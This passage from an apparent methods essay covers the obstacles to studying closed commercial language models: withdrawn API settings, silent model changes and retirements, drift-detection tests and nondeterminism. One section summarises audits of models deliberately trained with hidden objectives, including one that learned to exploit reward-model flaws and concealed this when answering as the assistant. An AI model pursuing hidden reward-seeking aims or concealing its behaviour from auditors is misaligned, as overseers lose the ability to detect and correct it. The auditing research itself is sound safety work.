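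Finally, a filter may stop the reply partway through. The Claude API then returns the same kind of refusal code as before. Michaelov and colleagues point out that most companies do not document such filters and users cannot predict how the filters will change the output.

### Controls that companies have withdrawn

Several settings that researchers relied on have disappeared from the leading models in the past two years, most of them in 2026.

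| Date | Model | What outsiders lost |
|---|---|---|
| 22 May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | Full text of the reasoning |
| 5 February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Prefilled answers |
| 16 April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Choice of temperature, top-p and top-k |
| 9 June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Option to switch reasoning off |
| July 2026 | Gemini 3.6 Flash | Choice of temperature, top-p and top-k |
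| 3 September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Choice of temperature and top-p, log-probabilities, option to switch reasoning off |

Prefilling meant writing the first words of the model's reply and letting the model continue. In the nurse experiment, a researcher could begin every reply with *The maximum dose is* and read the number that came next instead of searching through paragraphs of advice. Instructing the model to begin that way is a poor substitute, because the model may not comply and the instruction itself changes the prompt.

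Log-probabilities disappeared more gradually. According to an error message quoted in the OpenAI forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, reasoning models do not support them, although one user still got some from GPT-5.1. For the GPT-6 family, OpenAI tells developers to remove requests for log-probabilities and custom temperatures whenever reasoning is on. A researcher can presumably still get log-probabilities from GPT-6 Luna with reasoning off, but not from GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most capable model of September 2026, because its reasoning cannot be turned off.

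Some Google users also report being unable to get log-probabilities from newer Gemini models. In *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, one user says requests to two preview models had worked until that day and then began to fail. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, another gets log-probabilities from Gemini 2.5 Flash but not from 3.1 Pro or 3.6 Flash. These are individual customers' complaints and may not describe every version of the service.

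OpenAI has also deprecated the seed, a number meant to make sampling repeatable. Even before that, the company promised only its best effort and did not guarantee identical replies.

Companies have technical reasons for some of these limits. Google advises users to leave Gemini 3 at a temperature of 1.0 because its reasoning is optimised for that value, and lower settings can make it loop or perform worse. Companies hide a model's reasoning more to protect the product than for technical reasons. Fable 5 has a refusal category called "reasoning_extraction" for requests that Anthropic blocks under its rules against reverse engineering and duplicating a model's outputs.

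A setting that is silently ignored is more dangerous to research than one that produces an error. Anthropic rejects requests for an unusual temperature. AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1* says that users must set temperature to 1.0 and top-p to 0.99, or leave them unset. But OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, ignores temperature settings for Claude Sonnet 5, according to its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*. A blog post by the software developer Vincent Schmalbach says Google does the same for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and 3.6 Flash. In these cases, a researcher could run old code that sets the temperature to 0, receive ordinary-looking replies, and publish them as results at that temperature.

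### Whether the network caused the behaviour

Suppose that in the nurse experiment the service states a dose in 90 per cent of replies to nurses and 60 per cent of replies to everyone else. The network may give weight to the claim to be a nurse, or a classifier may block the control prompts more often, a router may send the two groups to different models, or a hidden instruction may mention professionals. Michaelov and colleagues call the difficulty of identifying the cause the credit assignment problem. They conclude that there is no reliable way to get round it with closed models, and that companies would have to offer either the language model on its own, as OpenAI once did with GPT-3, or full control over the parts around it.

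This is hard to dispute for chat products. With an API, a careful researcher can rule out many other explanations by specifying the model, writing the system prompt, offering no tools, declining the fallback model, and analysing classifier refusals separately. They can also compare two prompts on the same service. A hidden component that treats both prompts identically can make a difference between the results larger or smaller, but it cannot create one where the network makes none. The main concern is therefore components that might themselves react to the word *nurse*.

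That protection is missing when someone compares models from two companies, because the models' filters and amounts of reasoning may also differ. Michaelov and colleagues would allow such comparisons between complete products if the versions stay fixed and nobody claims to know why one product did better.

### Leaves or water

The information restriction problem is about measurements. The camping example tests whether the model gives a higher probability to *leaves* than to *water* as the filling for Marissa's sweater. Most of the probability will go to obvious words such as *clothes*. Suppose *leaves* has a probability of 10⁻⁶ (a log-probability of −13.8) and *water* 10⁻⁸ (−18.4). These figures are made up but not absurd. A researcher who can read all the probabilities needs only one run of the network to see that *leaves* is a hundred times as likely.

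A researcher who can only sample has to continue until the words appear. *Leaves* appears on average once in a million draws, and there is a 37 per cent chance that a million draws will not contain it. *Water* appears about once in 100 million. Sending a 30-token prompt 100 million times would produce about a hundred cases of *leaves* and perhaps one of *water*. At Claude Fable 5.2's price of $8 per million input tokens, this would cost $24,000, not counting the replies or the reasoning.

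Sampling might never work in practice. With top-p at 0.99, a word with a probability of one in a million is kept only if it and all the words below it add up to more than 1 per cent, which would take over ten thousand such words. That is unlikely in such a specific sentence, so the service would probably never produce either *leaves* or *water*, and the researcher could not tell a sensible choice from an impossible one.

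The log-probabilities that some APIs still offer would not help either. OpenAI returns at most the 20 most probable tokens at each position, and a word with a one-in-a-million probability will not be among them.

There is one way round this, where the service permits it. OpenAI's interface has a setting called logit bias, which adds a chosen number to the score of a chosen token before sampling. If a token has probability $p$ at temperature 1 and the researcher adds $b$ to its score, the new probability is

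$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{b}}{1-p+p\,e^{b}}$$

Adding 12 to the token's logit multiplies its term in the softmax formula by about 163,000. The probability of *leaves* then rises from one in a million to about 14 per cent, so the word would appear roughly 140 times in a thousand draws. The researcher can put the observed share into the formula and solve for the original $p$. This works only if the model continues the sentence directly, without reasoning first or opening with a remark to the user. The model must also accept the bias setting, and OpenAI warns that newer reasoning models do not accept every parameter. Still, control over the sampler's input can partly make up for a missing measurement.

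### Why asking the model is a different test

Showing the model both sentences and asking which makes more sense would be much cheaper, but the network would then compute how probable each answer is after that question, rather than how probable *leaves* is after *an old sweater with*. A model could answer correctly and still write nonsense about pillows, or answer incorrectly and write about them sensibly. Similarly, a native speaker may never make a certain grammatical mistake, yet hesitate when a linguist asks whether a sentence is correct.

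Michaelov and colleagues cite research on grammar in which the question format favoured larger models and those with more fine-tuning. The leading closed models are often both large and heavily fine-tuned, so tests that question the model may exaggerate their lead over open-weight models. Reasoning that cannot be turned off probably widens the gap between the two tests, because the model can work through the physics of sweaters in writing before it answers.

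A model's stated confidence may not match the probabilities it computes. If a doctor asks a model how likely each of its first three suggested diagnoses is, it will give percentages, but it generates them as text and cannot look up its own probabilities.

Researchers also have to score text. One reply to the nurse might recommend "500 mg", another "half a gram" and a third "two of the 250 mg tablets". A program that looks for exact matches will count these as different answers. Michaelov and colleagues list the usual alternatives, including a second language model as judge, and report that researchers have found systematic errors in all the automatic ones. Human raters have their own biases, and few people may be qualified to judge answers to hard questions. With probabilities, the researcher chooses the answers to compare in advance and doesn't have to interpret replies.

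### An experiment on access itself

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic tested how much different kinds of access help people audit a model. They gave a model a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. To create the objective, they first trained the model on invented documents about flaws in reward models, the programs that score replies during training. According to one document, reward models give higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, even where it does not belong. Then they trained the model to exploit some of these flaws. It also exploited others that appeared only in the documents, so it had apparently learned a general aim to do whatever reward models score highly.

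The teams knew none of this. Three teams had the weights and training data, and all three found the objective. They searched the data, tried to provoke revealing behaviour, and used sparse autoencoders, a method for finding meaningful combinations of units in a network's activations. The fourth team could only send prompts through an API and did not find the objective.

This result is suggestive, but the experiment was small. Only one team had restricted access, and it may have been less skilled or less lucky than the others. The other three received both the weights and the training data, so their success does not show which mattered more, and searching training data for odd documents about chocolate is not much like neuroscience.

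A follow-up by the same researchers makes the comparison less clear-cut, though they already knew the answer by then. When they had the model write the *user's* side of a conversation, it was much more likely to describe the behaviour that it concealed when replying as the assistant. This method doesn't require access to activations, but it does require control over the exact text that goes into the network, including the markers that separate the speakers. A commercial API normally inserts those markers itself and returns only the assistant's side.

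*AuditBench* (2026) also suggests that prompts can reveal a lot about a model. It consists of 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, and an AI agent that investigates them with different sets of tools. Tools for examining the network's internals sometimes helped, but the agent did best with tools for generating many varied prompts and examining the replies. The agent was not working through a company's filters, so the study provides little evidence about how well it would do against a commercial service. Together, the two studies indicate that access to a model's internals is valuable, but that part of what outsiders lack is ordinary control over the prompt.

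### What psychologists can add to behaviour

Psychologists also work mostly from behaviour. They cannot directly observe the probability that a volunteer will say *leaves*, and they too have to be careful about asking people to explain their actions, because people often give confident but wrong explanations.

A psychologist chooses the room, the instructions and how long each word stays on the screen. If a stranger had briefed every volunteer beforehand and would not disclose what he had told them, journals would reject the results. A hidden system prompt puts researchers in roughly that position. A hidden router can also send their prompts to different models under the same name, as if a colleague sometimes swapped in a different volunteer.

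Psychologists can also measure more than the answers. People take longer to name the colour of the ink when the word *green* is printed in red, even if they make no mistakes, so reaction times show a conflict that doesn't appear in the answers. An eye tracker records when a reader's gaze goes back to an earlier word, and could well detect a reaction to the sweater full of water before the reader said anything.

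The time a commercial model takes to reply is much less informative than a person's reaction time. It depends on how busy the servers are and on whether the user pays for faster processing of the same model, which OpenAI and Anthropic both sell. Anthropic's count of reasoning tokens is a better equivalent of a reaction time because it does not depend on the hardware. But it is a single number for the whole reply, so researchers cannot tell from it which word in the prompt caused the extra work.

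Outsiders studying a commercial model have no equivalent of brain imaging. A psychologist with a willing volunteer and an ethics committee's approval can book a scanner, even though its measurements are far cruder than what activation patching works with. The scanner measures changes in blood flow, averaged over very large numbers of neurons and several seconds.

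## Models that change or disappear, and laboratory strains that are preserved

A psychologist who scans a volunteer in March and again in June knows that both scans show the same person, but a researcher who sends the nurse prompts to a commercial model in March and the control prompts in June can't be sure of testing the same model. In between, the company may have assigned the model's name to a different model, changed the software or hardware that runs it, or withdrawn it. Michaelov and colleagues treat all these changes as the versioning problem, but the remedies differ. A company usually announces a new model or a retirement, while even its own engineers can miss a change in how it runs a model.

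### A name that passes to another model

Companies often offer a model under two names. One is the fixed name of a dated version, called a snapshot, such as gpt-4-0613 for the GPT-4 of 13 June 2023. The other is an alias, such as gpt-4, which points to whichever snapshot the company has chosen. OpenAI's *Deprecations*, a list of retirement dates, lists gpt-4 as an alias for the June snapshot, but an earlier snapshot dates from 14 March. A 2023 paper that identifies its model only as "gpt-4" could have tested either.

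The two snapshots behaved very differently on some tasks. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) gave both the same questions. They showed the models 500 prime numbers and asked whether each was prime. The March version was right 97.6 per cent of the time and the June version 2.4 per cent, as Scientific American reported in *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*.

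Narayanan and Kapoor, in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, pointed out that all 500 numbers were prime in the test that led many readers to conclude GPT-4 had got worse at mathematics. They gave the same models 500 composite numbers and found that the March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "composite", without either really checking. In one transcript, the March version listed the possible divisors correctly, then called the number prime without doing any of the divisions. Narayanan and Kapoor also objected to the programming test because it counted code as a failure if the reply contained anything else, and the June version had started adding explanatory text.

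Chen and colleagues later tested the models on a mix of primes and composites, and in *Analyzing ChatGPT's Behavior Shifts Over Time* they report 84 per cent accuracy for the March version and 51 per cent for the June version. If half of the numbers were prime and the models did as well on primes as before, the March version must have classified about 70 per cent of the composites correctly, and the June version nearly all of them. These estimates fit Narayanan and Kapoor's account of the June version but not of the March version. One possible reason is that Narayanan and Kapoor had left out composites with a factor below 30, which are easier to spot.

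Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a model's capabilities, which it mostly acquires in pretraining, from its behaviour, which companies adjust often and cheaply by fine-tuning. They see no evidence in the study that capabilities had declined. But most experiments measure behaviour. If a model refused nurses' requests for a dose less often in June than in March, the change would spoil a comparison between the two months even if the model's capabilities in pharmacology were the same.

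Users can expect an alias to switch to a different model, but Google has also redirected the names of particular models. According to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which copies Google's announcements, requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro have gone to Gemini 3.8 Flash since 1 December 2026. From 15 December, two weeks after Google gave notice, requests for Gemini 4 Argon will go to Gemini 4 Carbon. Google warns that some old code will break. Code that still runs will collect replies from a different model from the one being studied. Requests to a retired Claude model fail, which is inconvenient for a business but much safer for an experiment.

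### A changed service under the same name

Even when a researcher uses a snapshot, the company can change how it runs the model. The most detailed public account of such changes is Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, which describes bugs that degraded Claude's replies in August and September 2025.

From 5 August, one bug sent about 0.8 per cent of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for very long inputs. On 29 August Anthropic made a routine change to how it spread traffic among its servers, and the share rose to 16 per cent in the worst hour on 31 August. After one request went to the wrong server, the user's next request was likely to go there too, so the errors clustered in particular conversations.

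Another bug occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so a Thai word might appear in the middle of an English answer. A third bug sometimes removed the most probable token from consideration. In the cat example, an affected request could not produce *mat*, and *sofa* would come up 73 per cent of the time instead of 24. This bug depended on things like which operations ran before it and whether debugging tools were on, so the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

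Users noticed the problem before Anthropic did. Anthropic's evaluations missed it, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The company's privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. Anthropic says it never lowers quality because of demand or server load. Willison (2025), in *Anthropic status*, notes that another bug had affected Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 for 56.5 hours shortly before.

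Suppose that 16 per cent of requests went to the wrong servers and that those servers never stated a dose (an extreme assumption). A true rate of 90 per cent would then appear as 76 per cent. If the researcher had sent the nurse prompts in early August and the control prompts on 31 August, the bug alone would have produced a difference of 14 percentage points. Alternating the two kinds of prompt in random order spreads such a fault over both groups. This requires no extra prompts, and researchers who test mice do the same so that one group does not get all the morning sessions.

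Changes can also come from the system prompt, the instructions a company gives its model. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, mention three incidents in 2025 in which users of the social network X received a version of the chatbot Grok with an altered system prompt. Grok's developer, xAI, blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

### Testing for a silent change

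An outsider can look for changes in a model by collecting replies to the same prompts on two dates and running a two-sample test, which checks whether both sets could have come from the same distribution. Even identical requests produce varying replies, so replies from different dates have to differ more than replies from the same date to suggest a change.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, measure this with the maximum mean discrepancy. Let $P$ be the distribution of replies at the first date and $Q$ the distribution at the second, and let $k$ be a measure of how similar two replies are. Then

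$$\mathrm{MMD}(P,Q) = \mathbb{E}\,k(y,y') + \mathbb{E}\,k(z,z') - 2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(y,z)$$

where $y$ and $y'$ are two independent replies from $P$, $z$ and $z'$ are two from $Q$, and $\mathbb{E}$ means the average. The formula adds the average similarity within each date and subtracts twice the average similarity between dates. If nothing has changed, the terms cancel and the result is 0. For $k$, Gao and colleagues count the positions at which two replies have the same token. *Take 500 mg daily* and *Take 400 mg daily* match at three positions out of four, if each word is one token.

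Suppose a researcher asks a yes-or-no question five times in March and gets four yeses and one no, then asks it five times in June and gets one yes and four noes. Within each month, 6 of the 10 possible pairs of replies match. Of the 25 pairs that combine a March reply with a June reply, 8 match. The estimated discrepancy is 0.6 + 0.6 − 2 × 0.32 = 0.56.

A permutation test shows whether that discrepancy is large. The researcher pools all ten replies, divides them into two new groups of five and calculates the discrepancy again. If the model has not changed, the dates are arbitrary labels, so the real split should look like any other. Of the 252 ways to choose the first group, 52 give a discrepancy of at least 0.56. The p-value is the share of splits at least as extreme as the real one, here 52/252, or 0.21, so even a swing from 80 to 20 per cent could easily be chance. With twenty replies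 at each date and the same percentages, the p-value would be about 0.0004. There are then far too many splits to list, so software tries perhaps a thousand at random.

Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the token-matching version cannot detect some changes. For example, a service might always reply *yes yes* or *no no*, equally often, and then switch to *yes no* or *no yes*, also equally often. The two dates would have no replies in common, but each word would be equally common at each position on both dates, so the discrepancy would be 0 and the test would miss the change.

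To measure how well the test works, Gao and colleagues altered some open-weight models themselves. They quantised some (stored the weights with fewer digits to save money) and added a watermark to others. Then they had each model continue 25 fragments of Wikipedia articles. With about ten replies per prompt and a false alarm rate of 5 per cent, the test typically caught 77.4 per cent of the changes. It also caught fine-tuning more than half of the time after only 42 training steps, even when the training material was computer code and the prompts were from Wikipedia. This is useful to outsiders, who rarely know what a company has changed.

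They then tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, comparing each with the weights Meta had released, and eleven failed. One of them, Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B, was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is another company's model. No audit cost more than a dollar. Liang co-founded Together AI, whose services passed every test, but the team did not show the company its results before publication.

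A failed test does not prove that a company has swapped the model or made it cheaper to run. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) found large discrepancies between copies of the same model running on different software, even at a reputable provider. They also found the test much worse at detecting quantisation in small models, which it usually caught about 5 per cent of the time, roughly how often such a test raises a false alarm when nothing has changed.

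With Llama, an auditor can generate reference replies from the downloaded weights at any time. *DiFR* (2025) describes another test, by Zhu and colleagues, which checks how highly a local copy of the model ranks the tokens that the service produced. An auditor has no local copy of Claude or GPT-6, so the only possible reference is a set of replies that somebody saved earlier. A researcher who first suspects a change in June can't collect replies from the March version. Chen and colleagues published all of their replies, and Narayanan and Kapoor thanked them for making the study easy to reproduce.

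### Cheaper alarms

Log-probabilities allow a much cheaper test where a service still returns them. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues send the single letter "x" and request one token, along with the log-probabilities of the most likely candidates. The numbers vary a little between identical requests, so the team averages them over several requests at each date and calculates

$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\bar a_i^{(1)}-\bar a_i^{(2)}\right|$$

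where $\bar a_i^{(1)}$ and $\bar a_i^{(2)}$ are the average log-probabilities of token $i$ at the two dates, and $n$ is the number of tokens. A permutation test then shows whether $S$ is unusually large. On open-weight models that the team had altered, this could detect a single step of fine-tuning. Checking a model every hour for a year would cost $0.14 at the prices of GPT-4.1, compared with $146 for the test by Gao and colleagues.

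The team used this method to monitor 189 services from ten providers for over four months. With hourly tests on that many services, an ordinary 5 per cent threshold would have raised more than 200 false alarms a day, so they reported a change only if $S$ was above 1 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. They found 37 suspected changes at 29 services, and none at the 19 run by OpenAI itself. All but three of the changes affected open-weight models, where customers might have expected the most stability. When Chauvin and colleagues asked some of the providers about earlier suspected changes, two declined to give details and two did not reply. Outsiders cannot tell whether a given alarm was caused by new weights, a new system prompt or a different type of chip.

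A more recent method needs only the text of the reply. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) look for prompts where a model's two most likely first tokens are almost tied, as they describe in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*. Suppose *mat* and *sofa* both have a score of 2, and a small update raises *mat* to 2.05. At temperature 1, the probability of *mat* relative to *sofa* rises from 50 to 51 per cent, so an outsider would need thousands of replies to notice. At temperature 0.01, dividing by the temperature turns the gap of 0.05 into 5, so the probability rises from 50 to 99 per cent and a handful of replies is enough.

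The team finds such prompts by trying many very short ones three times each at temperature 0 and keeping any that produce more than one answer. Rounding and small variations in the hardware make exact ties fairly common, though they should almost never happen in theory. They found at least one such prompt on roughly three quarters of the 131 services they searched. In a separate run, they monitored 53 services for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. A public changelog confirmed one of these: in January 2026, Together AI had begun answering requests for a 7-billion-weight Mistral model with a different model twice the size.

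These methods are of little use for the leading closed models, which outsiders most need to check, because the providers have withdrawn log-probabilities and the choice of temperature. The 2026 study tested only cheap services, and the search failed on two of them because they hid the model's reasoning, which includes the first token. For a frontier model, outsiders can only compare whole replies, which takes many more requests and misses smaller changes.

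### The Codex withdrawal and the life of a snapshot

In March 2023 many researchers learned that a company could withdraw the model they were studying within days. On Monday 20 March OpenAI announced that it would shut down Codex, then a family of models for writing computer code, that Thursday (the company has since reused the name for a coding tool). In *OpenAI’s policies hinder reproducible research on language models*, Kapoor and Narayanan searched the abstracts of computer science preprints and found 96 that mentioned Codex. They call this a likely undercount because it leaves out papers published elsewhere and those still in preparation. But some of the 96 may have mentioned Codex only in passing, so the count is a rough measure of how much research the shutdown affected.

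After complaints, OpenAI let researchers apply to keep using its Codex models for a limited, unspecified period. Its list of retirements gives 4 January 2024 as the end date for one of these models, so the extension apparently lasted about nine months.

Kapoor and Narayanan also warned that OpenAI promised to maintain snapshots of its newer models for only three months. The March 2023 snapshot of GPT-4 actually remained available for three years, but from January 2024 only existing users could send it requests. Someone who had never used that snapshot therefore couldn't use it to check a GPT-4 study in 2025.

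The companies' retirement pages show how long other snapshots have lasted. The table measures each lifespan from the date in the snapshot's name, or the release date for Gemini, to the date the company stopped or will stop serving it.

| Model | Dated | Service ends | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first snapshot) | 14 March 2023 | 26 March 2026 | 36 |
| GPT-4 (second snapshot) | 13 June 2023 | 23 October 2026 | 40 |
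| Claude Opus 3 | 29 February 2024 | 5 January 2026 | 22 |
| GPT-4o (first snapshot) | 13 May 2024 | 23 October 2026 | 29 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 19 February 2025 | 19 February 2026 | 12 |
| GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | 14 January 2027 | 21 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 14 May 2025 | 15 June 2026 | 13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17 June 2025 | 1 December 2026 | 17 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 11 December 2026 | 16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | 30 November 2026 | 14 |

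Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists retirement dates between July 2025 and November 2026 for eleven dated snapshots. Their median life was 14 months, and the shortest was a year. OpenAI's snapshots have lasted longer, but the newer ones are disappearing sooner. These figures exclude models that are still available, so they slightly understate the typical life. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, was still active in November 2026, more than 13 months after the date in its name.

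If a team starts work three months after a model's release and publishes a year later, often nobody can repeat the study. The notice that developers give before retiring a model helps only those who are ready to act on it. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice and OpenAI six months for its main models, unless safety or legal compliance requires a shorter period. Yet OpenAI announced on 14 October 2026 that it would retire GPT-4.1 and the remaining GPT-4o snapshots on 14 January, three months later.

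### A mouse strain a century old

Researchers can still order C57BL/6, a strain of black mouse that the geneticist Clarence Cook Little began inbreeding in 1921. Breeders produce an inbred strain by mating brothers with sisters for at least 20 generations. Each generation removes about 19 per cent of the remaining genetic variation, so about 1.4 per cent is left after 20. The mice are then nearly as alike as identical twins, so a laboratory in Tokyo can work with practically the same animal as one in Boston.

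New mutations still arise in inbred strains. In a small colony, some of them spread to every animal by chance, a process called genetic drift, so two colonies that started out identical slowly diverge. After about 20 generations apart, geneticists treat them as separate substrains and add a code to the name. For example, C57BL/6J mice come from the Jackson Laboratory in Maine, while C57BL/6N mice descend from animals that the US National Institutes of Health received in 1951.

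Differences between substrains have misled researchers. C57BL/6N mice carry a mutation that damages the retina, which makes them a poor choice for experiments on vision. They also respond less strongly to cocaine than C57BL/6J mice, which have a defective gene that impairs insulin release. In 2001, one supplier's C57BL/6 mice turned out to lack the gene for alpha-synuclein, a protein central to Parkinson's disease, and laboratories had been using them without knowing it. Many papers still give the strain only as "C57BL/6", which does not identify the substrain, just as "gpt-4" does not identify the version of the model.

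To limit genetic drift, the Jackson Laboratory keeps a large stock of frozen embryos from a single line of C57BL/6J mice. Every few generations it replaces its breeding animals with mice grown from these embryos. Mutations that appeared since the last replacement disappear with the old breeders. The programme cannot undo drift from before the embryos were frozen, and it does not limit drift in colonies that universities have bred themselves for decades.

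A language model should be far easier to preserve than a strain of laboratory mice. Its weights do not mutate, and every copy is exact. At one or two bytes per weight, even a model with 3 trillion weights needs only 3 to 6 terabytes, which fits on a few ordinary hard drives. But users of closed models, unlike biologists, lack a supplier that continues to sell the old version.

### Stored weights and access to them

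In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, Anthropic commits to preserving the weights of every model it has released publicly, and of future models it uses heavily inside the company, for at least as long as the company exists. Before retiring a model, Anthropic will also interview the model about its development and use, and keep the transcript. Its reasons include research on past models, users' attachment to them, and the possibility that the models have morally relevant preferences.

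A company can keep a retired model's weights without giving researchers access to them. Anthropic acknowledges that retiring models restricts research and says it hopes to make past models available again, but it sets no date. It explains that the cost and complexity of offering models to the public grow roughly in proportion to their number. That is a good reason not to run every old model continuously, but a weaker reason not to run one for a week so that someone can repeat a study. Even a week would take up scarce computers and engineers' time, however.

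OpenAI says that some developers may be able to pay for dedicated capacity after a model's shutdown date, and tells them to contact its sales team. This might suit a company whose product depends on an old model, but it is unlikely to help a doctoral student who wants to rerun a thousand prompts.

Even a model restored from its saved weights might not behave exactly as it did in the original study. In August 2025, bugs changed Claude's replies without changing its weights. To repeat an experiment from that month faithfully, Anthropic would also have to restore the old sampling code and filters, but it has promised to preserve only the weights.

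## Random outputs and the meaning of sample size

Even if a company restored an old model together with its sampling code and filters, the same request might get different replies. Most of this variation comes from random sampling, but replies often differ even at temperature 0, where they should in theory be identical. In *LLM-Testing*, a blog post by the German consultancy trendig, 100 identical requests to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini at temperature 0 with a fixed seed produced 30 different answers.

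### Why temperature 0 does not guarantee the same reply

Computers store a network's numbers with limited precision and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008 and rounds this to 1,010. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), a study from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, reports that shuffling eight numbers 10,000 times and adding them up each time gave 102 different sums.

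Thinking Machines Lab found that these differences between runs come mainly from the way servers group requests. A busy server runs many users' prompts through the network together in a batch. In a large batch, each core can do a whole sum for one request. In a small batch, some cores would sit idle, so the software splits each sum among several cores and combines the parts afterwards, which changes the order of the additions. A reply can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service at that moment. A common earlier explanation was that a chip's many cores work in parallel and finish in an unpredictable order, but when the company repeated one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on the same chip, the results were identical to the last bit.

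The rounding differences are tiny and change the text only where two tokens have almost the same score. Thinking Machines Lab sent the open-weight model Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. The replies were identical for the first 102 tokens and then diverged at Feynman's birthplace, where 992 continued with *Queens, New York* and 8 with *New York City*. By the thousandth token there were 80 different texts, and the most common appeared only 78 times. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that reasoning models are especially vulnerable because a small early difference can change the whole chain of reasoning.

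The remedy is to make the software add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With routines that do this, all 1,000 replies about Feynman were identical. The routines are slower, however. In a test with a smaller model, the server took 42 seconds instead of the usual 26, an increase of about 62 per cent. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that the developers of SGLang, a program for running language models, later cut the slowdown to about 34 per cent.

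A request for repeatable replies can also slow down the other requests in its batch. In a test in *LLM-42* (2026), one such request among eleven reduced the server's total output by 56 per cent. The LLM-42 system instead generates tokens at normal speed, checks them, and redoes those that fail. *CoRun* (2026) describes padding batches to standard shapes so that the order of additions stays the same.

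Besides batching requests, servers often save their work on the beginning of a prompt and reuse it when another prompt starts the same way. In the experiments for *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026), the server handled one request at a time, so other users could not interfere. Reuse could still change a reply because it alters how many of the prompt's tokens the network processes in one pass. Quantising the model made replies diverge more. An earlier study cited in the paper found that benchmark scores shifted by up to 16.6 points when only the serving software changed, and it listed this kind of reuse among the causes. Servers are especially likely to reuse work when an experimenter sends nearly the same prompt hundreds of times.

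In some networks, other users' requests can affect the output through more than rounding. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token to a few of its many subnetworks, called experts. These have limited capacity, so the choice of experts can depend on what else is in the batch, as *DiFR* explains. *Vosti* (2026) accordingly treats repeatability as a requirement on the whole serving system, including its scheduling and saved work.

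A company willing to pay for slower servers could remove much of the variation caused by rounding, and people who run open-weight models on fixed hardware can already do so. Rounding matters little in most experiments on closed models. The leading ones no longer let users set the temperature, so deliberate sampling probably causes far more variation. Vilhuber (2026), in *Randomness in large language models*, advises researchers to treat outputs as draws from a distribution. Ong (2024), in *GPT-ology, Computational Models, Silicon Sampling*, points out that people do not always give the same answer either, and that psychologists have learned to sample from them. Rounding matters most to a researcher who rewinds a conversation, changes one word and wants to attribute every later difference to that word. That researcher has to rerun both the changed and unchanged conversations many times.

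### A thousand replies from one subject

A researcher can easily collect 1,000 replies in the nurse experiment and report a sample of 1,000. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2025) lists this among the errors in psychological research on language models. All the replies come from the same weights, so they are like 1,000 blood pressure readings from one patient. Those readings can establish that patient's average very precisely, but they don't show how blood pressure varies between people. Statisticians call the mistake of counting such readings as separate patients pseudoreplication.

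Terms borrowed from human studies make the mistake easier to make. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) counts 60 "LLM-participants" for each model. The researchers resampled these participants, which is a reasonable way to check how precisely they measured that model. But all 60 share one set of weights, so they are more like 60 sessions with one volunteer than 60 separate people.

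Replies from one model also differ from answers from a crowd. When many people guess a quantity, their errors partly cancel and the average is often very accurate. Lin cites a 2023 study by Aher and colleagues in which simulated participants did not reproduce this effect, because their errors were not independent.

Some researchers try to create a varied population by giving the model a different backstory for each reply. Each backstory is in effect another wording of the prompt, so the variety depends on the backstories and on how the one model responds to them.

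Different wordings do add information, but less than the number of replies suggests. Suppose the researcher writes 20 wordings of the question about the dose and collects 50 replies to each. Replies to the same wording will tend to resemble one another. The within-wording correlation, $\rho$, is the share of the total variation that comes from differences between wordings. It is 0 if the wording makes no difference and 1 if every reply to a given wording is the same. With $n$ replies in total and $m$ for each wording, the effective sample size is

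$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

This is the number of fully independent replies that would give an equally precise average. To see where it comes from, let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of a single reply. A part $\rho\sigma^2$ comes from the wording, and averaging over $n/m$ wordings divides it by $n/m$. The rest, $(1-\rho)\sigma^2$, is chance variation between replies to the same wording, and averaging over all the replies divides it by $n$. The variance of the average is therefore

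$$\frac{\rho\sigma^2}{n/m}+\frac{(1-\rho)\sigma^2}{n}=\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left[1+(m-1)\rho\right]$$

If the replies were independent, the variance of their mean would be $\sigma^2/n$, so the bracket is the factor by which the effective sample size shrinks. If $\rho$ is 0.5, the bracket is 1 + 49 × 0.5 = 25.5, and the 1,000 replies are equivalent to 1,000/25.5, or about 39, independent ones. If the model states a dose in 75 per cent of the replies, a researcher who treats them as independent will report a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, when the real margin is about 14.

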